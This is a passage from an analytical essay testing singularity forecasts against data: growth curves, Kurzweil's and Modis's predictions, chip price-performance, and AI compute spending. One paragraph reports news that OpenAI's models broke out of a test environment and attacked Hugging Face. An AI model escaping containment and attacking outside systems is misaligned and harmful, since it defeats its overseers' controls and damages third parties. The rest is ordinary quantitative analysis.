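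Elsewhere in the essay, however, he describes a different kind of growth. He suggests that AI may let researchers do ten years' work in a year, or in a month, and that robots may come to build other robots and data centres other data centres. Each of these loops raises the growth rate itself. If research really ran ten times faster, doubling times would shrink, and the curve would no longer look the same from every point. Growth could still be smooth, but it would not be exponential, and past experience of adapting to change would be a weaker guide to living through it.

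By July 2026 Altman was saying that the singularity had arrived. He told a podcast "We are now, like, in the singularity", according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), days after news that OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Elon Musk wrote much the same on X. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group disagreed because the models were still pursuing a task that people had set and OpenAI could shut them down. An exponential curve has no threshold that marks such an arrival, just as it has no knee. Quiroz-Gutierrez observes that in Altman's gradual version each new capability could count as one more sign of arrival.

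### Growth that does reach a vertical line

An exponential curve can become enormously steep, as it does at the right of the popular drawings, but it is never vertical. The slope of e^(*kt*) is *k* times its height, which is finite on every date. Kurzweil means only that the curve looks vertical, and he had already granted in the 2001 essay that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture".

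A line that really goes vertical needs a growth rate that rises with the quantity itself. The simplest equation for this is

d*y*/d*t* = *c* × *y*^(1+ε),

where *c* and ε are positive constants. If ε were zero, this would be ordinary exponential growth. With ε above zero, the growth rate is *c* × *y*^ε, which increases as *y* does. To solve the equation, collect the *y* terms on one side, d*y*/*y*^(1+ε) = *c* d*t*, and integrate from a starting value *y*₀:

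*y*^(−ε) = *y*₀^(−ε) − ε*ct*.

The right side falls steadily and reaches zero at time 1/(ε*cy*₀^ε). The left side can be zero only if *y* is infinite, so the formula blows up at that time. Since *cy*₀^ε is the initial growth rate, *y* becomes infinite after a time equal to 1 divided by the product of ε and the initial growth rate. At 5 percent a year and ε = 1, the case Hans Moravec worked out, this takes 20 years. It takes 200 years if ε is 0.1 and 2,000 years if ε is 0.01.

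Doubling times show the same thing without calculus. Each doubling of *y* multiplies the growth rate by 2^ε, so each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time that the last one took. Call the first doubling time *D* and the fraction *q*. The total time for endlessly many doublings is

*D* × (1 + *q* + *q*² + *q*³ + ...) = *D*/(1 − *q*).

If the first doubling takes time *D* and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before (*q* = 0.9), infinitely many doublings fit into a total time of 10*D*.

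| Each doubling is shorter than the last by | ε | Twenty doublings (a millionfold) take | Infinity arrives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | Just under 2*D* | 2*D* |
| 10% | 0.15 | 8.8*D* | 10*D* |
| 5% | 0.07 | 12.8*D* | 20*D* |
| 1% | 0.014 | 18.2*D* | 100*D* |
| 0% (exponential) | 0 | 20*D* | Never |

The first row is the halving that Bess read into Kurzweil's book. The lower rows are less dramatic than they sound. If each doubling takes 1 percent less time than the one before, the formula still reaches infinity in a finite time, but the reduction saves less than a tenth of the time over the first twenty doublings.

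A double exponential never reaches infinity in a finite time because its doubling times shrink by a smaller proportion each time. If a quantity's doubling times are 1, 0.90, 0.81, 0.73, 0.66 years and so on, each 10 percent shorter than the last, it reaches infinity after ten years. A double exponential behaves much like a quantity whose doubling times are 9 divided by 9, 10, 11, 12 and so on, which gives 1, 0.90, 0.82, 0.75 and 0.69 years. After ten years, that quantity has doubled 17 times and is about 130,000 times its starting value. It can keep doubling for ever because the sum of its doubling times has no limit.

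The first five doublings of the two sequences differ by a few hundredths of a year, so nobody could tell the sequences apart with a handful of noisy measurements. The same is true of curves fitted to the length of task an AI system can complete.

This limits what Winston's redrawing proves. Kelly concludes on The Technium that a singularity on an exponential curve is a phantom, "always near", and he is right about exponentials. But a hyperbolic curve goes to infinity at a fixed date, whatever the scale of the chart. If that date is year 20, it stays year 20 whether the chart stops in year 10 or year 19.

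Kurzweil's picture of the Singularity fits the hyperbolic equation better than it fits his formula. In his 2001 essay, he imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster, so that a year for them would be like a millennium. They would use their time to become cleverer and faster still, and once they ran a million times faster, an hour would bring a century of progress. Taken literally, this means the speed of progress rises in proportion to what progress has already achieved. That makes ε about 1, so growth reaches infinity within two doubling times instead of staying finite at every date.

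### The ceiling and when it shows

A curve that slows down has a standard formula too. For the logistic function it is

*X*(*t*) = *M*/(1 + e^(−α(*t* − *t*₀))),

where *M* is the ceiling, *t*₀ is the date at which growth is half complete, and α sets the steepness. It follows from a simple rule, which the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, puts in words: growth is proportional both to what has already grown and to what remains. Rabbits in a fenced field obey it roughly, and so do epidemics and the sales of a successful product. Long before the midpoint the formula is almost the same as the exponential *M*e^(α(*t* − *t*₀)). The S-curve does have one special point that no redrawing can move, the midpoint, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow.

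Some quantities have a ceiling because of how they are measured, as a share of the electricity supply cannot exceed 100 percent. In Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity*, an interview on an investment firm's website, Kurzweil shows a chart of renewable electricity and says that its exponential growth will "pass a hundred percent within ten years". He may mean that output will exceed today's demand, since he goes on to say that sunlight could supply ten thousand times what people need. Either way, the share cannot keep growing exponentially.

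Usually the ceiling is unknown, and the question is how soon the data would reveal it. Modis calculated how far an exponential runs ahead of the S-curve that it imitates. If the S-curve has reached a share *p* of its ceiling, the exponential is higher by *p*/(1 − *p*). (Modis describes the gap as a fraction of the ceiling, but his numbers are fractions of the S-curve's current height.)

| Share of the ceiling reached | Exponential is higher by | Ceiling as a multiple of today's level |
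|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 10 |
| 13% | 15% | 7.7 |
| 25% | 33% | 4 |
| 50% | 100% | 2 |

He thinks most people would agree that the two curves can no longer be confused once the gap between them reaches 15 percent. That is true of exact curves, but if measurements scatter by a factor of two, a 15 percent gap disappears in the noise, and the bend shows clearly only around the midpoint. His own example falls between these two points. Total US oil production since 1859 followed an exponential about as closely as an S-curve for 92 years, and the two curves diverged only in 1951, at around 20 percent of the ceiling.

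Early in an S-curve, the data determine only the growth rate and the current level, which fit many different ceilings. A ceiling ten times higher, with a midpoint 3.3 doublings later, produces practically the same early curve. When Modis fits an S-curve to world population from 1900 to 2009, it levels off at no more than ten billion people. When he fits one to the figures since the time of Christ, the ceiling is 1.75 trillion, in the year 2700. He says the second ceiling could be off by up to 75 percent either way and calls such distant dates more suitable for fiction. He also says this curve is 23 percent complete, which cannot be right, because six billion people are about a third of one percent of 1.75 trillion.

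Modis agrees that an exponential has no knee, but he accepts reading Kurzweil's knee as the point where a trend starts to have serious effects on society. He looks for that point on several S-curves. For oil he chooses the early 1930s, when cars had replaced nearly all the horses in personal transport and production was at 7 percent of its ceiling. He puts the point at 11 to 13 percent for transistors on a chip and 8 percent for population. He infers that a trend can grow at most about fourteenfold after it starts to have serious effects, and that this is far too little for a Singularity.

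The rule rests on three cases, and in each he chose the moment of impact by judgement after fitting the ceiling. He supports it with an analogy to young trees, which rabbits can destroy until they reach about a tenth of their full height. Computing price-performance is a counterexample. Computers already had serious effects on society in 2005, by any definition, and by Kurzweil's figures computing per dollar has since grown far more than fourteenfold.

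### How the S-curve forecasts turned out

Modis fitted an S-curve to US AIDS data up to 1988, when other forecasts ranged from pessimistic to catastrophic. He predicted from it that AIDS would level off at 2.3 percent of all deaths in the 1990s, and the figures followed the curve until treatment brought deaths down after 1995.

His forecasts for technology did worse. In 2012 he wrote that the internet rush was over for the time being. He expected the share of people online outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18 percent to a ceiling of 33 percent in ten years, with a second wave only after a decade of slow growth. Instead, the number of users kept climbing. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications, estimated that about six billion people were online in 2025. Even if that included every resident of the United States and the European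 Union, about 70 percent of people elsewhere would be online.

Modis expected transistor counts to increase less than eightfold over three more generations and reach a ceiling by the late 2020s. The newest chip on his chart, Intel's Poulson processor of 2012, had 3.1 billion transistors, so his limit was about 25 billion. Apple's M3 Max chip of 2023 has 92 billion. The comparison somewhat favors the M3 Max, which has graphics circuits as well as a processor, while Modis plotted Intel processors. But a thirtyfold increase in eleven years is one doubling every two and a quarter years, close to the pace he expected to slow.

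US oil output, supposedly the settled case, did not stay on its S-curve. The two points he gives, 7 percent of the ceiling in the early 1930s and 20 percent in 1951, put the midpoint in the early 1970s and imply that yearly output in 2023 should have been about a sixth of its peak. The US Energy Information Administration, which supplied his data, recorded 12.9 million barrels a day in 2023, well above the 1970 peak of 9.6 million. Output from the old fields did decline much as the S-curve implied, but then drillers learned to get oil out of shale, which started another curve on top of the first.

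### One S-curve after another

This is Kurzweil's answer to the claim that growth has a ceiling. In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, he says that he had already made the same point about S-curves in almost the same language. He repeats that his law covers only basic measures that span many paradigms. He says the number of internet users is not such a measure because "the number of people doing anything is going to saturate". He also excludes transistors per chip, which he says belong to a single paradigm, and population, AIDS cases and economic output, which he says are not information technologies. He relies instead on price-performance, which he said had shown no slowdown in more than a century.

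The distinction is fair, and Denning (2017) partly supports it. The speed of the fastest supercomputers rose by a factor of about a trillion between 1965 and 2015, doubling about every 1.3 years, and this growth depended on at least eight technologies besides the chips. A measure that draws on many technologies can keep rising when one of them stalls. In his reply, Kurzweil adds software to the list. Martin Grötschel, an expert in optimization, found that a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, a gain of 43 million times. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. This is only one benchmark problem, and other software may not have improved as fast.

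A succession of S-curves doesn't by itself produce exponential growth, however. If each new curve adds the same amount as the last in the same time, the series climbs in a straight line. Growth is exponential only if each new curve *multiplies* the level by the same factor in the same time, and faster than exponential only if the factors rise or the intervals shrink. In Kurzweil's history of computing, this happened several times. In oil, the second wave arrived after almost four decades of mostly falling output.

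Modis had already answered this objection in the chapter. He argues that a series of small S-curves forms part of a larger one with its own ceiling. The small curves are short and modest at first, grow longer and bigger toward the middle of the large one, and shrink again as it nears its ceiling. From this he derives the rule of thumb that if a worker who loads computers onto lorries notices the names on the boxes changing three times as often as they used to, the technology is about 87 percent exhausted.

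Both men therefore expect the intervals between innovations to get shorter, but Kurzweil takes this as a sign of acceleration and Modis as a sign that the end is near. The intervals alone cannot show who is right, because that also depends on whether each step is still as large, in multiples, as the one before. The one series that Modis worked through in detail did not turn out as he expected. He took Windows XP, the longest-lived version of Microsoft's operating system, as the midpoint, and concluded that the technology would be between 69 and 80 percent exhausted by 2012. Windows 10 came out in 2015 and went six years without a successor, longer than XP had.

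Kurzweil accepts that computing has a physical limit, but estimates in his reply that it will still improve by a factor of trillions, about as much as it has since it began. A trillionfold gain at one doubling every sixteen months would take 53 years. Modis expects demand for further improvement to run out well before computing reaches its physical limit, as it did for ever-faster cars and ever-thinner pocket calculators.

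The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who popularized the idea of a technological singularity, also commented on Modis's chapter. He defined the Singularity as the rise of superhuman intelligence through technology, whatever the shape of the curve. On this definition, the critical question is how much computation and software superhuman intelligence requires, and whether progress will reach that level. A ceiling would prevent the Singularity only if it fell below that level.

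## Did computing power follow the curve that Kurzweil drew?

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil expected supercomputers to match his estimate for the human brain, 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, by 2010. He expected $1,000 of computing to reach that speed around 2023, although another passage gives about 2020 for personal computers. Computing speed per dollar has kept rising very quickly since 2001, but more slowly than his formula predicts. Supercomputers reached his estimate about three years late, and $1,000 still does not buy that much computing speed.

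### The fastest machines

The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers twice a year by their speed on Linpack, a test in which they solve a large set of linear equations. One petaflop is 10^15 calculations per second, so Kurzweil's estimate for the human brain is 20 petaflops. At the end of 2010 the fastest machine on the list, China's Tianhe-1A, ran at about 2.6 petaflops, roughly an eighth of the target.

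TOP500's *Highlights* (2012) lists IBM's Sequoia as the fastest supercomputer in June 2012, at 16.32 petaflops. TechRadar's *Inside IBM's Sequoia* gives its theoretical top speed as 20 petaflops, so it matched Kurzweil's estimate for the brain in theory but not in measured speed. A later leader, Titan, reached 17.59 petaflops, according to insideHPC's *It's Official* (2013). The first machine to pass Kurzweil's estimate in measured speed was Tianhe-2, which TOP500's *June 2013* (2013) lists at 33.86 petaflops.

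Kurzweil's forecast started from Blue Gene, a machine that IBM was still building in 2001. He reported that it would deliver one petaflop, a twentieth of a brain's computing power, by 2005. Blue Gene/L, the machine IBM built, never exceeded 0.4782 petaflops, by TechRadar's figures, and no computer on the list passed one petaflop until 2008. Both milestones came about three years late, so his growth rate was nearly right but his starting date was too early.

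Kurzweil could not defend the 2010 date by arguing that neural networks use calculations that take less computing power. He adjusts for this in his formula for 1,000 dollars of computing, but he compares Blue Gene's ordinary calculations directly with the brain.

The speed of the fastest supercomputer on the TOP500 list doubled about once a year between 2008 and 2013, but only about every two years from Tianhe-2 in 2013 to El Capitan, which ran at 1,742 petaflops in November 2024. Vinding notes in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* that the 500th machine on the list fell below its earlier exponential trend around 2010 and the top machine around 2013. The list leaves out most of the clusters that AI companies have built, so it understates how much computing power the largest buyers now have.

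### What a thousand dollars buys

Graphics chips are the natural test of the 1,000-dollar forecast, because they do most of the world's neural-network calculations and cost far less per operation than ordinary processors. Their speed depends on the precision of the numbers they use. Full precision in this field usually means 32 bits per number, but neural networks tolerate more rounding, so the chips have special circuits that work much faster with 16 bits or fewer.

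Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090 went on sale in October 2022 at a list price of 1,599 dollars. It does about 83 trillion calculations per second at 32 bits and about 330 trillion at 16 bits. The RTX 5090 followed in January 2025 at 1,999 dollars and does about 105 trillion at 32 bits and 420 trillion at 16 bits.

Kurzweil's own chart gives a second check. In an interview with Bessemer Venture Partners, he puts its latest point, a Google computer, at 130 billion calculations per second per dollar. In his TED talk *The Last 6 Decades of AI*, Kurzweil (2024) adds a newer Nvidia chip at half a trillion.

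| Hardware | Arithmetic | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Times short of 2 × 10^16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 (2022) | 32-bit | 5.2 × 10^13 | 390 |
| RTX 4090 (2022) | 16-bit | 2.1 × 10^14 | 97 |
| RTX 5090 (2025) | 32-bit | 5.2 × 10^13 | 380 |
| RTX 5090 (2025) | 16-bit | 2.1 × 10^14 | 95 |
| Google computer on Kurzweil's chart | Not stated | 1.3 × 10^14 | 150 |
| Nvidia chip in Kurzweil's talk | Not stated | 5 × 10^14 | 40 |

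The 16-bit rows give the fairer comparison because Kurzweil's formula includes a discount for neural networks. Going down to 8 bits would halve the gap again, to a factor of a little under 50. Adjusting for inflation would also narrow every gap in the table, but by less than half, since 1,000 dollars in 2001 had the buying power of about 1,700 dollars in 2023. However, the list prices cover only the graphics card and not the computer it needs, which makes the gaps look smaller than they are.

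The figure in the last row probably depends heavily on low-precision arithmetic. A month before the talk, Nvidia had announced its B200 chip, with a top speed of 20 quadrillion operations per second. Dividing that by a price of 40,000 dollars gives exactly half a trillion operations per second per dollar, but that speed is for 4-bit arithmetic, in which a number can take only 16 values.

Hardware is falling further behind Kurzweil's formula. For 2026, the formula predicts that 1,000 dollars will buy 1.1 × 10^17 calculations per second, about 2,100 times what the RTX 5090 delivers per 1,000 dollars at 32 bits and about 520 times what it delivers at 16 bits. The RTX 5090 is about a quarter faster than the RTX 4090 but also costs a quarter more, so the speed that a dollar buys at list price hardly changed in the 27 months between their releases.

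### A smaller brain

The blogger polymath07 (2024), who spent much of a career making computer code run faster, reviewed Kurzweil's 2024 book in *Will our children become cyborgs?* and noticed that Kurzweil had lowered his estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain. The new estimate is 10^14 calculations per second, a hundredth of his 2005 figure and a two-hundredth of his 2001 figure.

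Kurzweil's forecast that 1,000 dollars would buy the computing power of one brain in 2023 holds only under the new target of 10^14 calculations per second. The Google computer on the chart delivers 1.3 × 10^14 for that price, which meets the new target but is about 150 times short of the old one, which was 200 times higher. If Kurzweil had used 10^14 in 2001, his formula would have given 2016, about seven years too early.

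The lower figure may still be the better one. For a report published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating the computing power needed to match the brain at its tasks. He concluded that 10^15 calculations per second is more likely than not enough, but that the true figure could be far higher or lower. Kurzweil's three estimates all lie within the range of reasonable opinion, but they differ by up to a factor of 200, so we can't learn much about his forecast from whether hardware has reached one of them.

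Blue Gene/L passed 10^14 calculations per second in 2005. If the new estimate is right, supercomputers have had the brain's raw computing power for two decades, and for most of that time nobody knew how to get anything like human intelligence out of them. polymath07 also reports Kurzweil's fallback claim that if 10^14 proves too little, computers will "soon" be able to simulate the proteins in every neuron. At the growth rates on his chart, "soon" could mean a few years or a few decades, depending on how much detail the simulation needs.

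Kurzweil gives a different number in his TED talk, where he says he worked out in 1999 that human-level AI would need "about a trillion calculations per second". As a total, this would be a hundred times below even his new brain estimate. It makes more sense as a trillion calculations per second per dollar, the unit on the chart he was pointing at. The chart shows 130 billion in 2023 and would reach a trillion about four years later, close to his 2029 date for human-level AI.

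### How fast the price fell

Kurzweil's formula has price-performance doubling about every eleven months at present. None of the measurements is that fast.

Kurzweil's 2024 chart runs from 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar in 1939 to half a trillion for the Nvidia chip, which he calls a 75-quadrillion-fold increase. That is 56 doublings in 85 years, or one every 18 months. In a radio interview with Science Friday, he gave the same figure for the Google computer, but the increase to that machine is only about 20-quadrillion-fold. The error is a factor of about four, which changes the average doubling time over the whole record by less than a month.

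In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, used a narrower measure, the speed per dollar of graphics chips. They examined 470 chips released between 2006 and 2021 and found that speed per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. It doubled about every two years for the chips that machine-learning researchers typically used, and about every three years for the fastest chips at any given time.

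| Measure | Period | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's 2001 formula | 2026 | 2.2 times a year | 11 months |
| Kurzweil's 2024 book | 2005 to about 2023 | 11,200 times | 16 months |
| Kurzweil's 2024 book | 1969 to 2016 | 2.8 billion times | 18 months |
| Kurzweil's TED talk | 1939 to 2024 | 75 quadrillion times | 18 months |
| polymath07's fit to the 2024 chart | 80 years | 52 doublings | 18 months |
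| Epoch AI, all graphics chips | 2006 to 2021 | About 60 times | 30 months |

Much of the difference between Kurzweil's and Epoch's figures arises because Epoch measures only 32-bit arithmetic, while Kurzweil plots the best machine he can find at each date, whatever kind of calculation it does. His curve therefore counts each move to less precise arithmetic as progress. For neural networks it is progress, up to a point, but a chip that has gone from 32 bits to 4 can halve the number of bits only twice more.

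His last points also rest on an estimated price because, as polymath07 notes, they represent Google's own AI processors, which customers can rent but not buy.

The difference between doubling every 11 months and every 16 adds up over time. Between 2005 and 2023, computing per dollar grows about 220,000-fold under the formula, compared with the 11,200-fold that Kurzweil reports. If price-performance doubled every 16 months from the level of the Nvidia chip in his talk, 1,000 dollars would buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second in about 2031. At Epoch's rate, it would do so in about 2037. That is eight to fourteen years later than he originally forecast.

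The long trend was also less smooth than the line fitted through it. polymath07 observes that on Kurzweil's chart the best machines made no progress between 1978 and 1988, and that the trend took another five or six years to catch up. A forecast based on the line in 1978 could have been wrong by a decade, even though the line was right over eighty years.

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus went back further, to calculation by hand. He estimated that computing performance had improved between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times since people calculated by hand, depending on the standard of comparison. Like Kurzweil, he found enormous growth, but he also found a sharp break in the trend around the Second World War, with slow progress before and very fast progress after.

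That break could also explain the upward bend in Kurzweil's chart of 49 machines, because slow exponential growth followed by fast exponential growth looks much like a double exponential when the data points are scattered. The two patterns lead to different forecasts, since the doubling time stays constant after a single break but keeps shrinking under a double exponential. The record since 2001 looks more like growth with a constant doubling time, and so does the straight line on Kurzweil's 2024 chart, which starts just before the break.

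In 2002 the Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi attacked arguments from such curves in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*. He argued that people had stretched an observation about the cheapest way to make chips into claims about processor speed, the cost of computing and even social change, and that the common versions of the law did not fit the record of the preceding decades. Kurzweil replied in 2003. His defence rested mainly on the measure he had already chosen in the 2001 essay, speed per unit of cost, which he said captures every kind of design improvement, such as doing many calculations in parallel, as well as the number of transistors.

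Kurzweil's 2001 essay describes Moore's Law as a quadrupling of computing power every 24 months, with twice as many transistors that also run twice as fast. Chips stopped getting much faster in the mid-2000s, which removed one of those doublings, and a forecast based on transistor speed would have failed. But graphics chips kept price-performance rising by running thousands of simple calculations at once, a kind of innovation that Kurzweil's broader measure includes. He had expected three-dimensional circuits instead. Manufacturers now stack memory chips, but they are also still shrinking transistors, more slowly and at greater expense. Processors made of carbon nanotubes, one of the technologies he suggested, are still confined to the laboratory.

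### Why AI computing grew faster than chips improved

Buyers can get more computing by buying more chips, without waiting for better ones. The supercomputer Tianhe-2 had 16,000 nodes and more than three million processor cores. AI companies have done the same on a far larger scale. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train the largest AI models has grown about fivefold a year, doubling roughly every five months. Chip price-performance doubles every two to three years, so it accounts for only a small part of that growth.

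Higher spending accounts for most of the remaining growth in computing power. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that the speed of the leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months since 2019, while the cost of their hardware had doubled every year. Speed therefore doubled one and a third times a year, and spending accounted for one of those doublings. The remaining third of a doubling implies that speed per dollar improved by about 26 percent a year, at the slow end of what Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found for graphics chips. Training runs have grown faster than the supercomputers because companies devote more of each machine to a single run, for longer, which also costs money.

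Predictions that the money would run out have a poor record so far. Vinding argued that the growth in training runs between 2012 and 2018 was largely unsustainable and seemed to have ended, citing DeepMind's losses, which rose from 154 million dollars in 2016 to 572 million in 2018. Growth resumed, and those losses now look small. His reasoning applies better to current spending, because it is large enough to compare with the whole economy.

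Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about 410 billion dollars on data centres and other capital goods in 2025. After their first-quarter results in 2026, they planned to spend about 725 billion that year, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported. World output is roughly 120 trillion dollars a year, about 165 times the 2026 plan. If spending kept rising by 77 percent a year, as it would from 2025 to 2026 under that plan, it would reach today's world output in nine years, since 1.77^9 is about 170.

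Spending cannot come close to equaling world output. If four companies kept increasing their spending by 77 percent a year, it would reach a tenth of world output after five years and a quarter after six and a half. A quarter is about what the world puts into investment of every kind, including houses, roads and factories. If the world economy grew 5 percent a year, spending would take less than a year longer to equal world output. The 77 percent is a single year's increase, and part of it pays for things other than AI, so the exact dates are unreliable. But any growth rate well above the economy's would eventually bring spending level with world output. At 40 percent a year, that would take about 15 years.

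Budgets would limit the growth of computing long before physics does. Vinding quotes the physicist Seth Lloyd, who calculated that computers doubling in power every two years would take 250 years to reach the limit of what a kilogram of matter can compute. Once spending grows no faster than the economy, computing for AI can grow only about as fast as chips improve, plus a few percent. Its doubling time would lengthen from about five months to about two years or more. AI progress that depends on ever more computing would then slow, unless better software made up the difference or AI itself made the economy grow much faster.

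### The falling price of a fixed ability

Better software already makes up a good deal of the difference for abilities that AI systems have had for a while. In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI tracked the price of the cheapest model that could reach a given benchmark score. Across benchmarks and scores, the price fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year, with a median of 50. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of doctoral-level science questions fell by a factor of about 40 per year. The fastest declines began only after January 2024, so the researchers were unsure they would last.

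A median price decline of fiftyfold a year makes chips look almost irrelevant, since their price-performance improves by less than half in a year. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found a slower decline in *The Price of Progress*, also from 2025. They compiled a large set of past and present prices for running benchmarks and found that the cost of a given score had fallen about five to ten times a year in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. After three years, a price that falls fivefold a year is 125 times lower, and one that falls fiftyfold a year is 125,000 times lower.

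Prices also reflect competition and profit margins, which can't shrink forever. To separate these from technical progress, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models that anyone can download and run, then divided out the falling cost of hardware. They found that algorithms had improved about threefold a year, which is still faster than any of the rates for chips in the table above. The same study found that the cost of running the newest and best models on these benchmarks had been rising, because they are larger and use more computation on each question.

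## Does the long run of history show progress heading for the vertical?

Records of computing speed go back little more than a century, but the line in the popular drawings represents all of human progress, and Kurzweil's milestone chart starts at the Big Bang. If human progress has been accelerating for thousands of years, a steep rise in AI would only continue an old pattern. Writers who argue that this pattern exists rely on lists of great events or on estimates of population and economic output.

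### Urban's time travellers

Urban measures progress in "Die Progress Units". One unit is the number of years a person would have to travel forward to die of shock at what they found. In the passage, which Gizmodo reprinted, a unit took more than 100,000 years in hunter-gatherer times, about 12,000 years after people took up farming, and "a couple hundred years" after the Industrial Revolution. The last traveller goes from 1750 to 2015, a span of 265 years.

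The whole curve therefore depends on three numbers, and Urban arrived at each by imagining how somebody would react. He tests a few alternatives. For example, he thinks a man from 24,000 BC who visited 12,000 BC would shrug, so the hunter-gatherer unit must be longer than 12,000 years. But he never asks whether a visitor from 1850 would also have died in 2015, so 265 years is only an upper limit. The middle figure is imprecise too, since the dates he uses for it, 12,000 BC and 1750, are nearly 14,000 years apart.

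The unit shrank about eightfold at the first step and about 45-fold at the second. The next one would last about 32 years if it shrank eightfold again, or about six if it shrank 45-fold. Urban suggests a couple of decades. Someone who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear weapons, and people can reasonably disagree about whether anyone born in 1940 has seen more.

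### Twenty-eight milestones

Kurzweil's lists of events are longer and have dates. His chart "Countdown to Singularity", which has two logarithmic axes, is based on one of them. Another chart early in his 2005 book uses dates that Modis had collected for his own study of change. Modis took 302 events from 15 timelines, looked for clusters, and identified 28 "canonical" milestones, counting back from the year 2000.

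Modis acknowledges that only 12 of the 15 timelines were independent. One reached him without dates, so he supplied them, another consisted of Modis's own guesses, and some entries came from an assignment a biology professor had posted for his class. Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar" was the only timeline with dates for the whole span from the Big Bang to the twentieth century.

The table lists eight of his milestones and adds a column he does not give, showing the time to the next milestone as a share of the milestone's age.

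| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next milestone | Gap as a share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milky Way, first stars | 10 billion | 6 billion | 60% |
| First multicellular life | 1 billion | 570 million | 57% |
| Asteroid collision, first primates | 55 million | 26 million | 48% |
| *Homo sapiens* | 555,000 | 230,000 | 41% |
| First cities | 11,000 | 6,100 | 55% |
| Greek city states, Buddha | 2,437 | 997 | 41% |
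| Steam engine, political revolutions | 223 | 123 | 55% |
| Modern physics, radio, cars, aeroplanes | 100 | 50 | 50% |

The full list shows the same pattern. Of its 27 gaps, 26 lie between 35 and 75 percent of the milestone's age, and the average is just over half. Whether a milestone concerns galaxies or steam engines, the next one comes about halfway between it and the year Modis compiled his list. It would be strange for a law of nature to depend on that year.

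A simpler explanation is that people remember recent events in more detail. Suppose a list contains *c*/*a* events per year for the period around *a* years ago. Neighbouring events then lie about *a*/*c* years apart, so log(gap) = log *a* − log *c*. This is a straight line on two logarithmic axes, and the gap shrinks toward zero as events approach the present.

Such a list can show acceleration where there was none. Suppose exactly one great event happened in every century of the past 100,000 years, and a compiler keeps all the events of the last 200 years, half of those from 400 years ago, a tenth of those from 2,000 years ago, and so on. Entries from around 2,000 years ago would be about 1,000 years apart, and those from around 20,000 years ago about 10,000 years apart. The gap is half the events' age, as in the table. This is why Benjamin Franklin, in Kevin Kelly's example on The Technium,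 would have seen the line end in 1800.

In an afterthought to his chapter, Modis himself concedes that fading memory alone would be enough to explain his pattern. Somebody had told him that he should have included Facebook, which was "just as important as the Internet", and he wondered whether people a thousand years from now would have heard of either. When Kurzweil answered Kevin Kelly in 2006, he fell back on the claim that the milestone charts show only that acceleration has happened, not when it will end. Progress may well have accelerated, but the charts do not establish that, because a list of milestones like this would look the same if it had not.

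### Choosing the points

The biologist PZ Myers attacked the choice of events on his blog, Pharyngula. Kurzweil's chart counts the arrival of mammals, primates and humans as milestones. Myers pointed out that a similar series of divisions leads to the cow, so the first few billion years of the chart would look the same for cattle as for people. The human branch looks like the main line because Kurzweil chose the milestones from a human point of view.

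In *Postscript Re*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000) asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fitted the curves he wanted. He showed that a pessimist could easily do the same by choosing Sputnik, the Apollo landings, the space shuttle and the failed Mars probes of the late 1990s to suggest that space exploration was coming to a halt. As a child in the 1960s, Lanier had watched the civil rights movement, the anti-war movement, women's liberation and gay rights follow each other at shorter and shorter intervals. Plotting these as milestones would have predicted a singularity of human sympathy in about 1969. He also imagined dinosaurs extrapolating their own growth until their descendants could touch the moon.

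In *One Half of an Argument*, published on Edge, Kurzweil (2001) assured Lanier that the trends become clearer as more points are added. His example was computing, where nobody will find a calculating device from 1901 that gives better value than one from 2001. He is right about that, because anyone can check each machine's speed and price. But Lanier had asked about Kurzweil's exponential theory of history, which also included the Cambrian explosion. Adding more lists of great events to a chart of that history doesn't help if their compilers all forget older events at the same rate.

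Kurzweil conceded in the same reply that transport was "resting at the top of an S-curve". Aircraft speed is a clear example. Maurice Prévost set a record of 204 kilometres an hour in 1913, and an SR-71 reconnaissance aircraft reached 3,530 in July 1976, an average of one doubling every 15 years. No crewed jet has officially flown faster since. Had the doubling continued, the record would now be about 34,000 kilometres an hour, faster than a satellite in low orbit. The fastest passenger flights are now slower than they were before 2003, when Concorde, which flew at twice the speed of sound, retired without a replacement.

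His explanation is that telephones and video calls now meet most of the needs that transport used to meet. But the number of air passengers rose from under two billion in 2000 to about four and a half billion in 2019, even as communication kept getting cheaper. People wanted to fly more than ever, but not at fares that would cover supersonic fuel bills. The cost of flying rises steeply with speed, and no new paradigm took over.

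### More milestones in 2025 than in a century

Extending a milestone curve produces predictions. When Kevin Drum extended Kurzweil's line for Washington Monthly, it implied that world-changing inventions would be arriving about a week apart by 2005. Modis made a formal fit to his own 28 dates and stated in his summary that the exponential pattern implied more milestones in 2025 than in the whole twentieth century.

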